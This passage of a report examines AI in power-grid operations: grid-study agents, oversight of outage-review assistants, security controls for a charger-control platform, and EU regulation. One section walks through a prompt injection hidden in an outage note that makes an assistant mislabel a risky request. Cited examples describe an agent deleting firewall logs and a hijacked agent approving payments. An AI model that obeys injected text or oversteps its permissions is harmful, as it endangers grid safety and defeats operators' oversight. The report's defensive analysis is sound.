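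The report also suggests that language models should pass the exam that NERC requires of human operators, along with task-specific tests. The task-specific tests would be more informative, because a model can answer exam questions correctly and still load yesterday's grid data when asked about today.

### When language models run grid studies

The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is developing agents that run grid studies, using language models that can start other programs and choose their next step from the results. OATI's account of the laboratory's talk in Montreal describes an agent that looks for overloaded lines and unsafe voltages, identifies paths for moving power, and checks the generators' settings. After recommending an action, it simulates equipment failures again to see whether the grid would withstand them. A conventional power flow solver does the calculations.

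The solver removes one source of error, because language models are unreliable at long calculations. But the laboratory found that they also have a limited grasp of formal grid models, make up types of data, and sometimes fail to follow instructions, for example by writing a database query in the wrong language.

A valid query for the wrong data is more dangerous than a query in the wrong language, which usually fails with an error message that staff notice. For example, a town might draw 40 MW at night and 90 MW in the evening through two identical lines, each able to carry 60 MW. An operator asks whether one line can go out of service at 6 p.m., but the agent loads grid data from 3 a.m. The solver correctly calculates from that data that the other line would carry 40 MW. The agent then reports that the outage is safe, even though the remaining line would have to carry 90 MW at 6 p.m., well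 over its 60 MW limit.

OATI's account gives no success rates for these agents. Even a small error rate at each step adds up over a study in which an agent must choose the right data, identify the right equipment, set up the case and report the result. If each step is correct 95 per cent of the time and errors are independent, all four are correct in only 81 per cent of studies. A useful test would report results for each step separately and distinguish studies that stopped with an error from studies that finished with a wrong answer.

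Choi and colleagues also describe a group of agents that negotiated a demand response plan. One agent proposed cuts that would keep peak load below a limit, another looked for customer savings, a third rejected changes that would make homes uncomfortable, and a fourth looked for flaws. The agents' plan met the load limit, but a single success does not show how reliable the method is. If the agents use the same language model, the one looking for flaws may share the others' mistakes. Ordinary software could check the load limit by adding up the customers' planned consumption.

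### An instruction hidden in an outage note

Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that makes it follow instructions from someone other than its operator. It works because the operator's instructions and the documents the model reads reach it as one text, with no reliable boundary between them.

Suppose a company asks to take one of the town's two lines out of service on a weekday evening. The request gives the correct line and time, but someone has added a sentence to the free-text note telling automated tools to list the request as having no effect on customers. The assistant follows this instruction and puts the request under routine work in the nightly report. A reviewer with three and a half minutes per request may approve it without noticing that the remaining line would be overloaded by 30 MW.

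CAISO receives outage requests from many transmission owners, generating companies and utilities. A stolen account at any of them might be enough for the attacker, who would not need to break into the grid operator's own computers. Latitude Media reports that Genie runs entirely inside OATI's own data centres. This helps keep CAISO's data private but doesn't stop a harmful sentence that arrives in an ordinary request.

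The sentence could also take effect long after it arrived. Genie searches old outage records for similar cases, so a note from last spring might influence the summary of a new request. OATI says Genie's agents share information through a common coordinating program, so such text could also pass from one agent to another.

One defence is a filter that looks for suspicious instructions, but a strict filter would also stop many legitimate outage notes, which are full of instructions such as "call the control centre before switching" or "treat both circuits as unavailable". If it wrongly flagged 2 per cent of 700 daily requests, staff would have to examine 14 false alarms a day. Even if a filter catches 95 per cent of attacks, an attacker who tries 20 different wordings has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts are independent.

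Filters are still worth using against crude attacks, but the system should stay safe when one fails. The table shows how other safeguards would limit the damage in the town.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The assistant cannot approve the request or change a line's limit | Staff may believe a false summary |
| Separate permissions | The agent that reads notes cannot run code or send messages | Its false summary can still reach other agents |
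| Structured output | Software copies the line's name and times from the request form, so the model cannot alter them | The model can still choose the wrong risk category |
| Solver check | A power flow calculation finds 90 MW on a line that can carry 60 MW | It misses conditions that appear only in the note |

Separate permissions are especially important for designs like eGridGPT, whose coordinating program writes and runs its own code. That code should run on an isolated computer with a copy of the grid data and no connection to the control system. Otherwise, a hidden instruction could make the program run code that interferes with the control system, which is much worse than producing a wrong summary.

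The solver check is the strongest of the four because it doesn't use the note, but this also means it can miss conditions that appear only there. If the note says that a second line must stay off while the crew works nearby, and the request form has no field for this, the solver tests the wrong situation. The report should therefore show the original note next to the summary, and the form should have a separate field for any additional equipment.

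RC West also has a safeguard that does not depend on a summary. In the 30 minutes before a critical planned outage starts, the transmission company must now ask the RC West operator for spoken approval. A written procedure determines which outages need this approval, so a false risk category in a nightly report should not remove the requirement.

The published accounts of Genie and eGridGPT describe no tests with hidden instructions. A grid operator could run such a test with little effort by adding harmless instructions to copies of old requests and counting how many summaries change. The operator should repeat the test after every model update, because a new version may respond differently to the same text.

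### When a person has to approve the answer

OATI presents human review as a backup in case the model misses an important event. This works only if reviewers also look at the requests the model did not flag. They may stop checking those requests after months of good reports.

Suppose that 14 of the day's 700 requests contain a serious error, and that staff without an assistant find 70 per cent of these errors. The table gives the average number staff would miss per day, assuming that they confirm every error the assistant finds and that the errors it misses are no harder for people to find than the others.

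| Assistant | Staff check every request | Staff check only flagged requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 missed | |
| Finds 60 per cent of errors | 1.7 missed | 5.6 missed |
| Finds 90 per cent of errors | 0.4 missed | 1.4 missed |

A good assistant reduces the number of errors staff miss, even if they trust it too much, but staff who check only what a mediocre one flags miss more errors than they would without an assistant. A grid operator therefore needs to know the assistant's detection rate and how reviewers behave when they use it. The operator can measure both by adding fictitious requests with known errors and removing them before they reach any other system. It can also hide the assistant's assessment for a random sample of requests and compare reviewers' decisions with and without it. Neither OATI nor Choi and colleagues report such a test, so the published evidence does not show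 how well human approval works as a safeguard.

Time pressure is worst in an emergency. Choi and colleagues estimate, from the size of the grid rather than from alarm logs, that a control room could have received more than 100,000 alarms a day during the Texas winter storm of 2021, compared with about 1,000 on an average day. That is more than one alarm per second instead of one every minute and a half. Nobody can check each alarm at that speed, so an assistant that groups alarms would be most useful when staff are least able to notice its mistakes.

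The same report proposes a screen that shows only the data relevant to the current problem. Operators have eight monitors on average, and less clutter could help them. But if the model chooses what appears, an operator cannot easily notice what it left out. Frequency, overloaded lines and the most serious alarms should stay visible whatever the model selects.

RC West's emergency rules show how people can act on a computer's warning when they have little time to check it. If the real-time grid assessment indicates that the next failure could cause a widespread collapse, staff have 15 minutes to show that the warning is false. If they cannot, they must contact the affected transmission operator and begin preliminary measures, such as pausing scheduled maintenance. This warning comes from a grid calculation, but the same principle applies to a language model's output. Staff can act on a doubtful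 warning when the response causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, but they should not follow doubtful advice to approve an outage or ignore an alarm until someone has confirmed it.

Staff must also be able to work without the assistant. If they no longer read whole requests, they may lose the skill to recognise a bad summary. Control rooms have used training simulators since the 1970s, so staff can practise on them with the assistant switched off. In some exercises the assistant should stay on and give a plausible wrong answer, because staff would notice an outage immediately but might miss an error.

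### Documents, studies and safety decisions

CISA and its partner agencies advise against using language models to make safety decisions in operational technology. Much of what Genie does is compatible with that advice. If Genie finds the wrong procedure, the operator can read the title and search again. If an agent sets up a planning study badly, an engineer has days to find the mistake. OATI reports that looking up a procedure now takes seconds instead of minutes, a benefit that requires no control over equipment.

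At the same meeting, EPRI distinguished between using language models to automate reports and studies and using AI to help operators make decisions. Outage review falls between the two. Summarising a request is paperwork, but the summary becomes part of a safety decision if a reviewer approves the outage without reading anything else. Similarly, putting the most urgent alarms first helps an operator choose what to read, but hiding the others keeps the operator from judging whether they matter.

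A grid operator can therefore use a language model fairly safely if an independent check would catch its mistakes before they affect the grid. For the town's power line, that check is a power flow calculation with the correct evening demand, which a conventional solver can run in less than a second.

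## The joint government guidance of December 2025 applied to a load-control system

A company that controls 200,000 car chargers cannot catch every mistake with a single calculation. Errors and intruders can enter through price feeds, vendors' software, the company's own servers and the devices in customers' garages. On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies published advice on managing such risks, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA and Australia's cyber security centre wrote it with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and the national cyber agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. The advice is voluntary and leaves existing legal duties unchanged.

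The agencies organise it around four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff to work with it and without it.
2. Decide whether AI suits the task, and examine the data, the vendors and the existing equipment.
3. Set up governance and assurance, with clear responsibilities, audits and tests.
4. Build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms, so that the AI can fail without stopping critical operations.

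Both of the document's worked examples are about predicting when machines need maintenance, which only requires an AI to read data. The charging company's AI has to control equipment, so some of the advice needs adapting.

Two later guides, neither specifically about AI, add detail about networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) produced *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* with partner agencies, including the Australian centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), which announced it on 15 January 2026. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), co-authored with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, followed on 29 April. Under zero trust, no user or device gets access merely because it is already inside the network, and defenders plan as if an intruder were there too. The version histories of the December guidance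 and the zero-trust guide list no revisions.

The table arranges the main controls in the order in which a charging project would need them.

| Control | Failure it addresses | Evidence an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a simpler method | The AI adds risk for little gain | Results of both methods on the same past nights, with a pass mark set beforehand |
| Vendor terms | A hidden component or remote update changes how chargers behave | A component list that matches the installed software, and a test with the AI features off |
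| Data pushed out, with no standing route back in | An intruder on the AI's server reaches the control network | Firewall rules and a record of a failed attempt to connect inwards |
| Tests on separate equipment | A fault first appears on customers' chargers | Test records for every charger model, including the failures |
| Logs under the AI's own identity | Staff cannot tell the AI's decisions from other commands | One change in load, traced from the input data to the chargers |
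| Safe operating bounds | A wrong schedule moves too much load | A record of the system refusing such a schedule |
| Thresholds for returning to conventional control | The AI keeps running while its results get worse | The list of thresholds and the dates on which each one triggered |
| Incident plan that includes bypassing the AI | Staff lose time working out how to switch it off | The date, duration and problems of the last exercise |

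### Choosing the method and the vendor

CISA advises companies to check whether an established method would meet their needs before they add AI. For overnight charging, ordinary software might be enough. A company that pays day-ahead prices knows every price for the coming night once the exchange publishes the auction results, and the software can then rank the hours by price. The company doesn't need to forecast these prices, so nobody can mislead it with a manipulated forecast, and it can check its price feed against the exchange's published results.

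The company could use AI only to predict what is uncertain, which is how many cars will be plugged in and how much energy they will need. Suppose sorting the known prices saves 15,000 of the 17,500 euros that the AI saves by shifting an hour of charging. The AI then adds 2,500 euros for each hour of charging it shifts, which the company can compare with the cost of the extra servers, data and staff. In its maintenance example, CISA sets targets before the project starts, such as 25 per cent less downtime. The charging company should do the same, because it is easy to find a reason to keep a system after paying for it.

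An agent built on a language model would be a poor choice for commanding chargers. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by ASD's ACSC with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, advises using such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Under this advice, an agent could draft customer notices but should not hold the keys that sign charging commands.

A company that buys its AI depends on what the vendor discloses. CISA wants buyers to ask which AI features a product contains, where the vendor hosts the model, and whether the product works without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. The contract should also state when the buyer can turn off the AI features. A vendor that learns its AI can give bad advice should tell customers, even if no ordinary security flaw is involved.

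The company should also get a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. When researchers discover a flaw in a widely used component, the company can check the list to see whether its systems are affected. But CISA notes that the list's minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software, so it may not identify which version of the model is running. The company should therefore also ask for a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and compare it with the installed file after every update. Older equipment rarely comes with a component list, so the zero-trust guide recommends looking at the vendor's lists for newer products and at how the vendor handles vulnerabilities.

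The contract also has to cover training data. CISA warns that measurements that normally disappear quickly can persist in statistical form in a model trained on them. Charging records can reveal when people leave home, so the company should decide whether the vendor may use them to train models for other customers. If a small company cannot get all these terms, it should probably insist on the right to switch the AI off, because that right still helps if the vendor has disclosed too little.

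### A narrow route back for commands

CISA prefers designs in which the control network sends data out to the AI and the AI has no permanent connection back in. An intruder who takes over the AI's server then cannot simply continue into the control network. A data diode enforces this one-way flow in hardware. The arrangement suits an AI that predicts when equipment will need maintenance, because a person can read the prediction and send a mechanic.

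The charging company also has to get its schedule to the chargers, or the schedule saves nothing. NSA (2025) allowed for such cases when it announced the guidance, recommending that companies push data out to a separate AI system "where appropriate".

The company could configure the chargers to open every connection themselves. The NCSC recommends this because a device that accepts no incoming connections is harder to attack from the internet. However, the server sends commands back over the same connection, so this setup does not block harmful commands.

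Using two diodes, one in each direction, doesn't solve the problem either, because a diode controls which way a message travels but doesn't check its contents. NCSC advises against this design if software on the protected side has to process untrusted messages, since a flaw in that software could let an attacker in. For two-way traffic, it recommends a cross-domain solution, which is a set of controls built for one data flow, with hardware protection at the most important boundaries.

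The charging company could apply the same idea on a smaller scale:

1. The control network copies charging data to a staging server in a separate network. The AI can read only this copy.
2. The AI leaves its proposed schedule on the staging server. It cannot open a connection to the control network.
3. Every five minutes, a small program in the control network, called the gateway, collects the proposal. It accepts only a group of chargers, a start time, a power level and an expiry time, and discards everything else.
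4. The gateway adds up all the proposed changes and applies the company's limits.
5. It writes and signs new commands for the chargers, so nothing written by the AI reaches them directly.

The addition in step 4 is essential. Suppose the AI divides the 150,000 idle chargers into 150 groups of 1,000. Starting one group adds a harmless 7 MW. A check that looked at each proposal separately would approve all 150 groups, and together they would add 1,050 MW.

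NCSC also says that analytics systems should not control equipment directly. This design formally follows that advice because the gateway issues the commands. But most commands will repeat what the AI proposed, so the protection comes from the limits the gateway enforces. The gateway should therefore contain no learned model, and its code should be short enough for engineers to review every line.

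The connection to the chargers needs both signatures and encryption. In the zero-trust guide, CISA puts signatures first for most industrial equipment, partly because unencrypted messages still get through after a certificate (a digital proof of identity) expires. But it calls for encryption on networks that belong to someone else, and home chargers use their owners' internet connections. With encryption, an expired certificate would cut off a charger, so the company should stagger the expiry dates to avoid losing contact with all 200,000 at once.

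Engineers and vendors still need remote access for repairs. CISA strongly recommends a jump host, a well-protected computer that serves as the only entrance. It should require a second proof of identity besides the password, which was all attackers needed at the Polish wind and solar farms. It can also record each session and allow access only during an agreed maintenance period.

### Tests without an agreed pass mark

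CISA recommends a gradual approach, with tests on separate equipment before any live operation. This approach suits an AI grid controller too. The charging company's laboratory should have every charger model in its fleet, because real equipment can reveal faults that a simulation leaves out.

Suppose one charger model starts charging immediately after a power cut, but the simulation assumes that every charger waits for a random delay. If a regional power cut affects 30,000 of these chargers while cars are plugged in, 210 MW of demand returns at once. The laboratory would find this fault by switching a single charger off and on. Other useful tests are delivering a command twice, setting a clock to the wrong time, and taking a server offline for an hour.

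CISA warns against both exposing real operating data in test systems and depending on artificial data. As a compromise, the company could replay data from real nights after removing customers' names and addresses. It should still protect the test system well, because a charging pattern can sometimes identify a household.

Even a careful tester cannot say exactly when the AI has passed. CISA acknowledges that international AI standards are mostly designed for information technology, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for operational technology. It refers operators to three documents from the European standards body ETSI on securing AI models and their data, but warns that they must judge for themselves whether such standards fit their equipment. One auditor may accept 500 passed test scenarios, while another may ask for 5,000. The company can reduce this uncertainty by basing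 its pass marks on physical limits, such as the largest change in load that the grid operator can absorb.

### What logs can show

CISA recommends logging an AI's inputs, outputs and decisions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. After a sudden jump in load, staff can see whether the command came from the AI, an engineer or the timer.

A log shows whose credentials were used, but that is not always who was in control. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an AI agent that approves purchases. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs show only a trusted agent doing its normal work, which delays detection.

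The charging company can detect many such attacks by comparing the AI's proposal, the gateway's command and the load the chargers measure. If all three show an increase of about 20 MW, the system is working as intended. If the AI proposed 20 MW but the gateway's command was for 45 MW, the fault or intruder is in the gateway or between it and the AI. If the command was for 20 MW but the load rose by 90 MW, the chargers may be receiving commands from another source.

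The AI must not be able to delete these records. In another example from ASD's ACSC, someone asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The zero-trust guide recommends sending logs to storage outside the control network and ensuring that the network can't be controlled from there.

Logs can also help explain a decision. CISA encourages operators to explore tools that make an AI's reasoning understandable, but leaves open whether these tools are good enough for operational technology. The company can answer some questions without such tools. Suppose the AI started charging 90,000 cars at 2 a.m. Engineers rerun the same version of the model on the logged inputs and get the same result. They then replace the logged prices with the exchange's official ones, and the model starts charging only 25,000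 cars. The wrong prices therefore caused it to start charging the other 65,000.

To explain a past decision with this method, the company has to keep every model version, all the inputs and any random numbers the model used. The method doesn't predict how the AI will respond to untried inputs, so the operating bounds have to hold whatever the AI does.

### Limits that act faster than people

CISA advises operators to limit an AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. A person cannot approve every command to the 200,000 chargers. If each charger receives two commands a night and each approval takes ten seconds, staff would need more than 1,100 hours to approve one night's commands. They could instead approve a single graph of the night's total load, although people often stop checking carefully when the proposals are usually good.

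Even one approval can take too long. If all the idle chargers started at once, the frequency could reach a dangerous level in about 11 seconds at its initial rate of change. An operator who needs 30 seconds to read an alarm and respond would be too late. For the same reason, a charger that helps the grid by reducing its power when the frequency falls must do so without waiting for an operator's approval.

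CISA recognises that problems with an AI in active control can escalate before operators notice them, and suggests safety thresholds at which people can intervene. The charging company could divide decisions by how quickly they have to happen:

- Staff approve the night's plan and the limits in advance. The gateway lets the AI make changes within them, up to 50 MW per minute.
- If the AI proposes a load more than 100 MW away from the plan, the proposal waits for a person. Until then, the chargers follow the existing plan.
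- Each charger responds to the grid's frequency by itself, using thresholds that engineers approved beforehand. The AI has no part in this.

People still decide how the system may behave, but they make the most urgent decisions before the emergency.

The zero-trust guide distinguishes two ways of detecting abnormal behaviour. Specification-based detection uses fixed rules, such as the limit of 50 MW per minute. It works from the first day but misses abnormal behaviour that stays within the rules. Baseline-based detection uses statistics to learn what is normal. It can detect subtler problems but needs data from every kind of operation. If the company collected data only from April to September, the first freezing night might trigger a false alarm because cars need more energy in the cold.

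In the December guidance, CISA suggests that operators can move from fixed limits towards anomaly detection as they gain experience. The charging company should add anomaly detection but keep its fixed limits, because an attacker who changes the load a little more each week could shift the baseline used to detect anomalies.

CISA also recommends setting thresholds for returning to a system without AI. The company might return to its timer if the measured load differs from the plan by more than 20 MW for ten minutes, or if the price feed stops for half an hour. It has to expect false alarms. Suppose the AI has a serious fault on one night in 200, and the thresholds catch 95 per cent of these faults but also trigger on 2 per cent of normal nights. In 10,000 nights, they would trigger about 48 times for a real fault and 199 times without one, so about one alarm in five would be real.

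If the fallback is a timer that still charges most cars cheaply, false alarms cost the company only the AI's extra savings on about seven nights a year, so it can use sensitive thresholds. That false-alarm rate would be unacceptable if every alarm stopped all charging. Switching to the timer must also stay within the gateway's limit, or the fallback could itself cause the sudden change in load it is meant to prevent.

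### Bypassing the AI during an incident

CISA recommends adding the AI's possible failures, and ways to bypass or replace it, to existing safety and incident plans. Staff need a different response for each part of the system that might fail.

| What has failed | What staff disconnect | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Price feed | The feed | Charging on the exchange's published prices or the timer |
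| The AI or its server | The collection of its proposals | The gateway sends the timer's schedule |
| The gateway | All commands from the company | Each charger switches to its default schedule at a random time |
| The manufacturer's update server | Firmware updates | Charging and the company's commands |

The second row is possible only because the gateway and the timer do not run on the AI's server. If all three shared a server, staff would have to disconnect the gateway and the timer to remove the AI.

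CISA's zero-trust guide recommends deciding in advance when to disconnect a system and who may do it. It advises companies to review the plan at least every three months and test it at least once a year. For the charging company, a realistic test would be to switch off the AI on an ordinary evening without warning the staff on duty, then measure how long they take to restore a stable schedule and how many cars are not fully charged by morning.

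Staff should still be able to monitor the system when the control network is disconnected. NCSC explains that operators can cut the other connections and keep sending measurements out through a data diode, which lets nothing back in. The charging company and the grid operator could then still see the total load.

After the incident, staff have to restore a version of the AI they can trust. For ordinary software, a clean copy from before the attack is usually enough, but a copy of last week's model may not help if someone has been altering the training data for months. The company should therefore keep older models together with the data used to train them, and repeat the laboratory tests on the restored version before connecting it.

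### A short safety case

COGNITO's scores can show which harms deserve attention, but an auditor also needs to know why the company believes it has controlled a particular harm. A safety case sets this out. It states a claim about a system in defined conditions, gives the argument for the claim, and provides evidence for each step. The charging company's claim could be:

With up to 200,000 7 kW chargers, no schedule from the AI can change total load by more than 50 MW per minute. An intruder who controls all the company's servers can change it by no more than about 140 MW per minute.

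The second figure assumes the worst case, in which all 1,400 MW of chargers receive the same command and spread their response over ten minutes.

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The AI can reach the chargers only through the gateway | Network rules and failed attempts to connect by another route |
| The gateway adds up all proposals and limits the total change | A code review and a test with 150 proposals that are harmless one by one |
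| Every charger applies its own random delay | Laboratory results for each model and firmware version |
| The company's servers cannot replace the firmware | Separate signing keys and a failed attempt to install an update |
| The grid can absorb both rates of change | Written confirmation from the grid operator, including the conditions it assumed |

None of these steps depends on how the AI makes its decisions. The company can retrain the model every week without weakening the claim, whereas a proof about a neural network's outputs applies only to one set of weights. The case also doesn't require an explanation tool or a general standard for AI. But it covers much less. A retrained model could still waste money or leave cars uncharged, so the company has to test for those problems separately.

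The firmware step is the weakest. An intruder at the manufacturer could send an update that removes the random delay, and the chargers would accept it because its signature is valid. The company could ask the manufacturer to update no more than 5 per cent of chargers per day. A harmful update would then affect at most 70 MW on the first day, leaving time to stop it, provided the chargers themselves enforce the waiting period or a second organisation has to approve each batch.

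The company should withdraw the safety case, and return to the timer until it has corrected the problem, if any of the following happens:

- The fleet's total power exceeds 1,400 MW. For example, another 50,000 chargers of 11 kW would raise the worst case from 140 to 195 MW per minute.
- The company connects a charger model or firmware version that it has not tested.
- Someone changes the gateway or opens another route to the chargers.
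- The measured load changes by more than 50 MW in a minute, and neither a power cut nor the chargers' response to the grid's frequency explains it.
- Staff fail the yearly bypass exercise or do not hold it.
- The grid operator withdraws its confirmation.

CISA states that people remain responsible for functional safety. The company should therefore name the person who can withdraw the case, preferably someone whose pay does not depend on the AI's savings.

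Several aggregators can each have a valid case and still respond to the same price at the same time. If four cases each allow a change of 50 MW per minute, the combined change could reach 200 MW per minute, so the grid operator has to add them up.

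## Which laws and standards apply to an AI that dispatches or prices power

The joint guidance of December 2025 is not legally binding. Binding rules do exist, but they often depend on what a company owns or what business it is in, so the same algorithm can carry strict duties at one company and none at another. Three systems show the differences: a grid operator's dispatch model, the platform that controls 200,000 home chargers, and an algorithm that bids a battery into the wholesale market.

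### The safety component test in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Point 2 of its Annex III includes AI that is meant to be a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. In July 2026 the EU clarified what a safety component is, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). A component qualifies in either of two ways:

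- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers people or property.

A dispatch model is mainly an optimisation tool that finds the cheapest schedule. The amended Act excludes AI that companies use solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency or automation, so a vendor might describe its product that way to avoid the high-risk duties. But the exclusion does not apply if the AI's failure would endanger health and safety. A dispatch model that leaves too few generators running can force the operator to disconnect customers, some of whom may depend on medical equipment at home. On the wording alone, there is a good argument that the model is high-risk, however the vendor describes it.

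An AI system that could damage only property may stay outside the high-risk category, because the definition includes property but the exception for dangerous failures covers only health and safety. An example is an optimiser whose worst mistake would overheat a transformer in an empty field.

Whether an AI system is high-risk also depends on the company using it. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, that company must be a "critical entity", according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald. National governments designate critical entities under a separate EU directive on the resilience of essential services. A national grid operator is an obvious candidate. The directive also covers companies that offer aggregation or demand response, but a government does not have to designate every one of them. If two aggregators ran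 the same software and only one was designated, only that one would be using a high-risk system.

A vendor may not know which of its customers are designated, because customers do not have to disclose it. McCann FitzGerald notes that designated customers can instead require compliance with the high-risk rules in their procurement documents.

### How the Commission treats forecasts and prices

The European Commission has drafted examples for electricity. The table combines them with McCann FitzGerald's summary of which ones count as high-risk.

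| AI system | High-risk in the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drone controls that guard a site | Yes | They directly protect the infrastructure |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It monitors critical functions |
| Demand forecasts for optimising the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
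| Warnings of possible outages | No | They are one precaution among several |
| Forecasts of grid imbalances, supervised by a person | No | There is no direct link to harm |
| Monitoring of grid networks for cyberattacks | No | Its only purpose is cybersecurity |

A pricing model that shifts load only indirectly most resembles the imbalance forecast. The Commission leaves that forecast out of the high-risk category because it sees no direct link between the forecast and the harm, although it accepts that a bad one can mislead market players, cause suboptimal dispatch and affect grid stability. By the same reasoning, a model that sets tomorrow's tariff is probably not a safety component if drivers decide for themselves when to charge.

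This reasoning is much weaker if the chargers respond automatically. A false low price could then start 150,000 idle chargers and add 1,050 MW within seconds, without anyone making a separate decision. The Act's exception for dangerous failures also does not include the word "direct". The draft examples date from May 2026, two months before the EU adopted that exception, so the Commission may have to revise them.

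The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cannot settle the matter, because they state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They were still a draft when Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) described them on 12 November.

None of the electricity examples in the Commission's draft guidelines covers an AI that sends commands to generators or chargers, and the draft's reasoning fits such an AI badly. The Commission classifies a system that detects heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk and compares it to an emergency button. The bridge can operate without the system, but people could be hurt if the system misses a danger. A grid cannot operate without dispatch, so a dispatch model is not an extra safeguard. If the final guidelines covered only extra safeguards, an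 AI that raises an alarm could face stricter rules than one that dispatches power.

The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, in the Commission's view, an AI system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, even when humans are involved. An operator therefore cannot avoid the high-risk category just by having a person approve each schedule.

The platform's technical design could affect whether any of its AI counts as high-risk under the AI Act. If every charger applies its own random delay, a wrong schedule cannot cause a sudden jump in demand, and the company can argue that a failure of its AI would endanger nobody. The gateway that limits the AI's proposals protects the grid, but it follows fixed rules that engineers wrote, so it probably would not count as AI under the Act. The platform would then contain no high-risk AI. This is reasonable if the limits work, but the Act would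 not require anyone to check them.

### Duties from December 2027

As of December 2026, none of the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Until then, the Act imposes few duties on a company that dispatches power with AI. The company must help its staff learn about AI, but the amended Act does not require any particular level of knowledge.

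If a dispatch model is high-risk, its provider will have to meet these requirements:

| Requirement | What it could involve for a dispatch model |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Studying foreseeable failures, such as a missing weather feed |
| Data quality (Article 10) | Checking that the training data include rare winter peaks |
| Documentation and logs (Articles 11 and 12) | Tracing a schedule back to the model version and the inputs |
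| Information and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | Explaining the model's limits and letting operators override it |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Testing against altered training data and adversarial perturbations |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Following written procedures for tests and updates |

The grid operator that uses the model has its own duties to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the model, and keep its logs for at least six months. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

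Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers many of the attacks on forecasts and measurements, but it doesn't set how large an alteration a model must withstand. One provider could test its model with temperatures altered by half a degree, while another might use two degrees. The Act also lets providers of AI for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance, so no outside body has to examine the results.

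European standards are supposed to make such requirements more precise. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching part of the Act. The first, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, appeared in October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that it covers Article 17. Following it therefore shows that a provider works in an orderly way, not that its dispatch model can withstand an attack. The other standards were still in development in October, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service keeps up to date. The standards bodies had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

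Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

Older systems can remain exempt for much longer. If an aggregator starts using a high-risk model in November 2027, the Act will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Replacing the forecasting method would probably count as a significant change. Retraining the same network every week on new data might not, even though it can change the network's behaviour enough to invalidate a proof of its maximum error. AI intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if its design has not changed. That date could matter for state-owned grid operators, but state ownership alone may not make a company a public authority.

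A blackout caused by AI may not lead to a report under the AI Act either. Critical entities in the energy sector already have to report disruptions within 24 hours under the resilience directive. Under the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, as described on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, they therefore need to file an extra report under the AI Act only if an incident violates fundamental rights. An example would be an AI that discriminated against low-income areas when managing the power supply. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the AI regulator might learn about dangerous dispatch errors only if the energy authorities pass the reports on. Germany may find this easier than other countries because its Federal Network Agency regulates electricity networks and is now also the central authority for the AI Act.

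### European rules on cyberattacks and trading

The EU's network code on electricity cybersecurity, Regulation 2024/1366, comes closer to regulating effects. It ranks a company's business processes by how much a cyberattack on them could disrupt electricity flows between countries. National authorities use this ranking, the electricity cybersecurity impact index, to identify "high-impact" companies, which must apply minimum security controls, and "critical-impact" companies, which must apply stricter controls to their most important processes. Both groups must assess their risks, check their suppliers and report serious attacks within four hours of recognising them as reportable.

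The code would very likely cover a national grid operator. It can also cover aggregators and charging companies, but only after an authority has identified them. The platform with 200,000 chargers is a strong candidate because its 1,400 MW is more than many power stations produce. A battery trader is less likely to qualify unless it controls a large amount of power.

However, the code deals with attacks. If an intruder starts all the idle chargers, the company has a cybersecurity incident. If the company's own forecast wrongly shows a very low price and the chargers all start, demand jumps by the same 1,050 MW without an attack. Some of the controls, such as testing updates before installation, would help in both cases, but the duty to report might apply only to the attack.

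The EU also has a broader cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive. It covers aggregators and operators of charging points, but usually only if they have at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in both annual turnover and total assets. A charging company can control hundreds of megawatts with a small staff because its operations are largely automated. Governments can include smaller companies whose failure would be especially harmful, but they first have to identify them.

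For trading algorithms, the main rule is Article 5a of REMIT, the EU regulation against abuse in wholesale energy markets. The EU added the article in 2024. It applies when a computer decides the timing, price, quantity or other details of an order with little or no human involvement. The trader must:

- set limits on its trading and prevent erroneous orders;
- test and monitor the system, and have a plan for when it fails;
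- notify the national regulator and ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators;
- keep records for five years, and describe its strategies, limits and tests if the regulator asks.

The battery algorithm clearly falls under this rule. A forecasting tool is not covered if a person reads its price forecasts and writes every order, but it becomes part of an algorithmic trading system once software turns its forecasts into bids.

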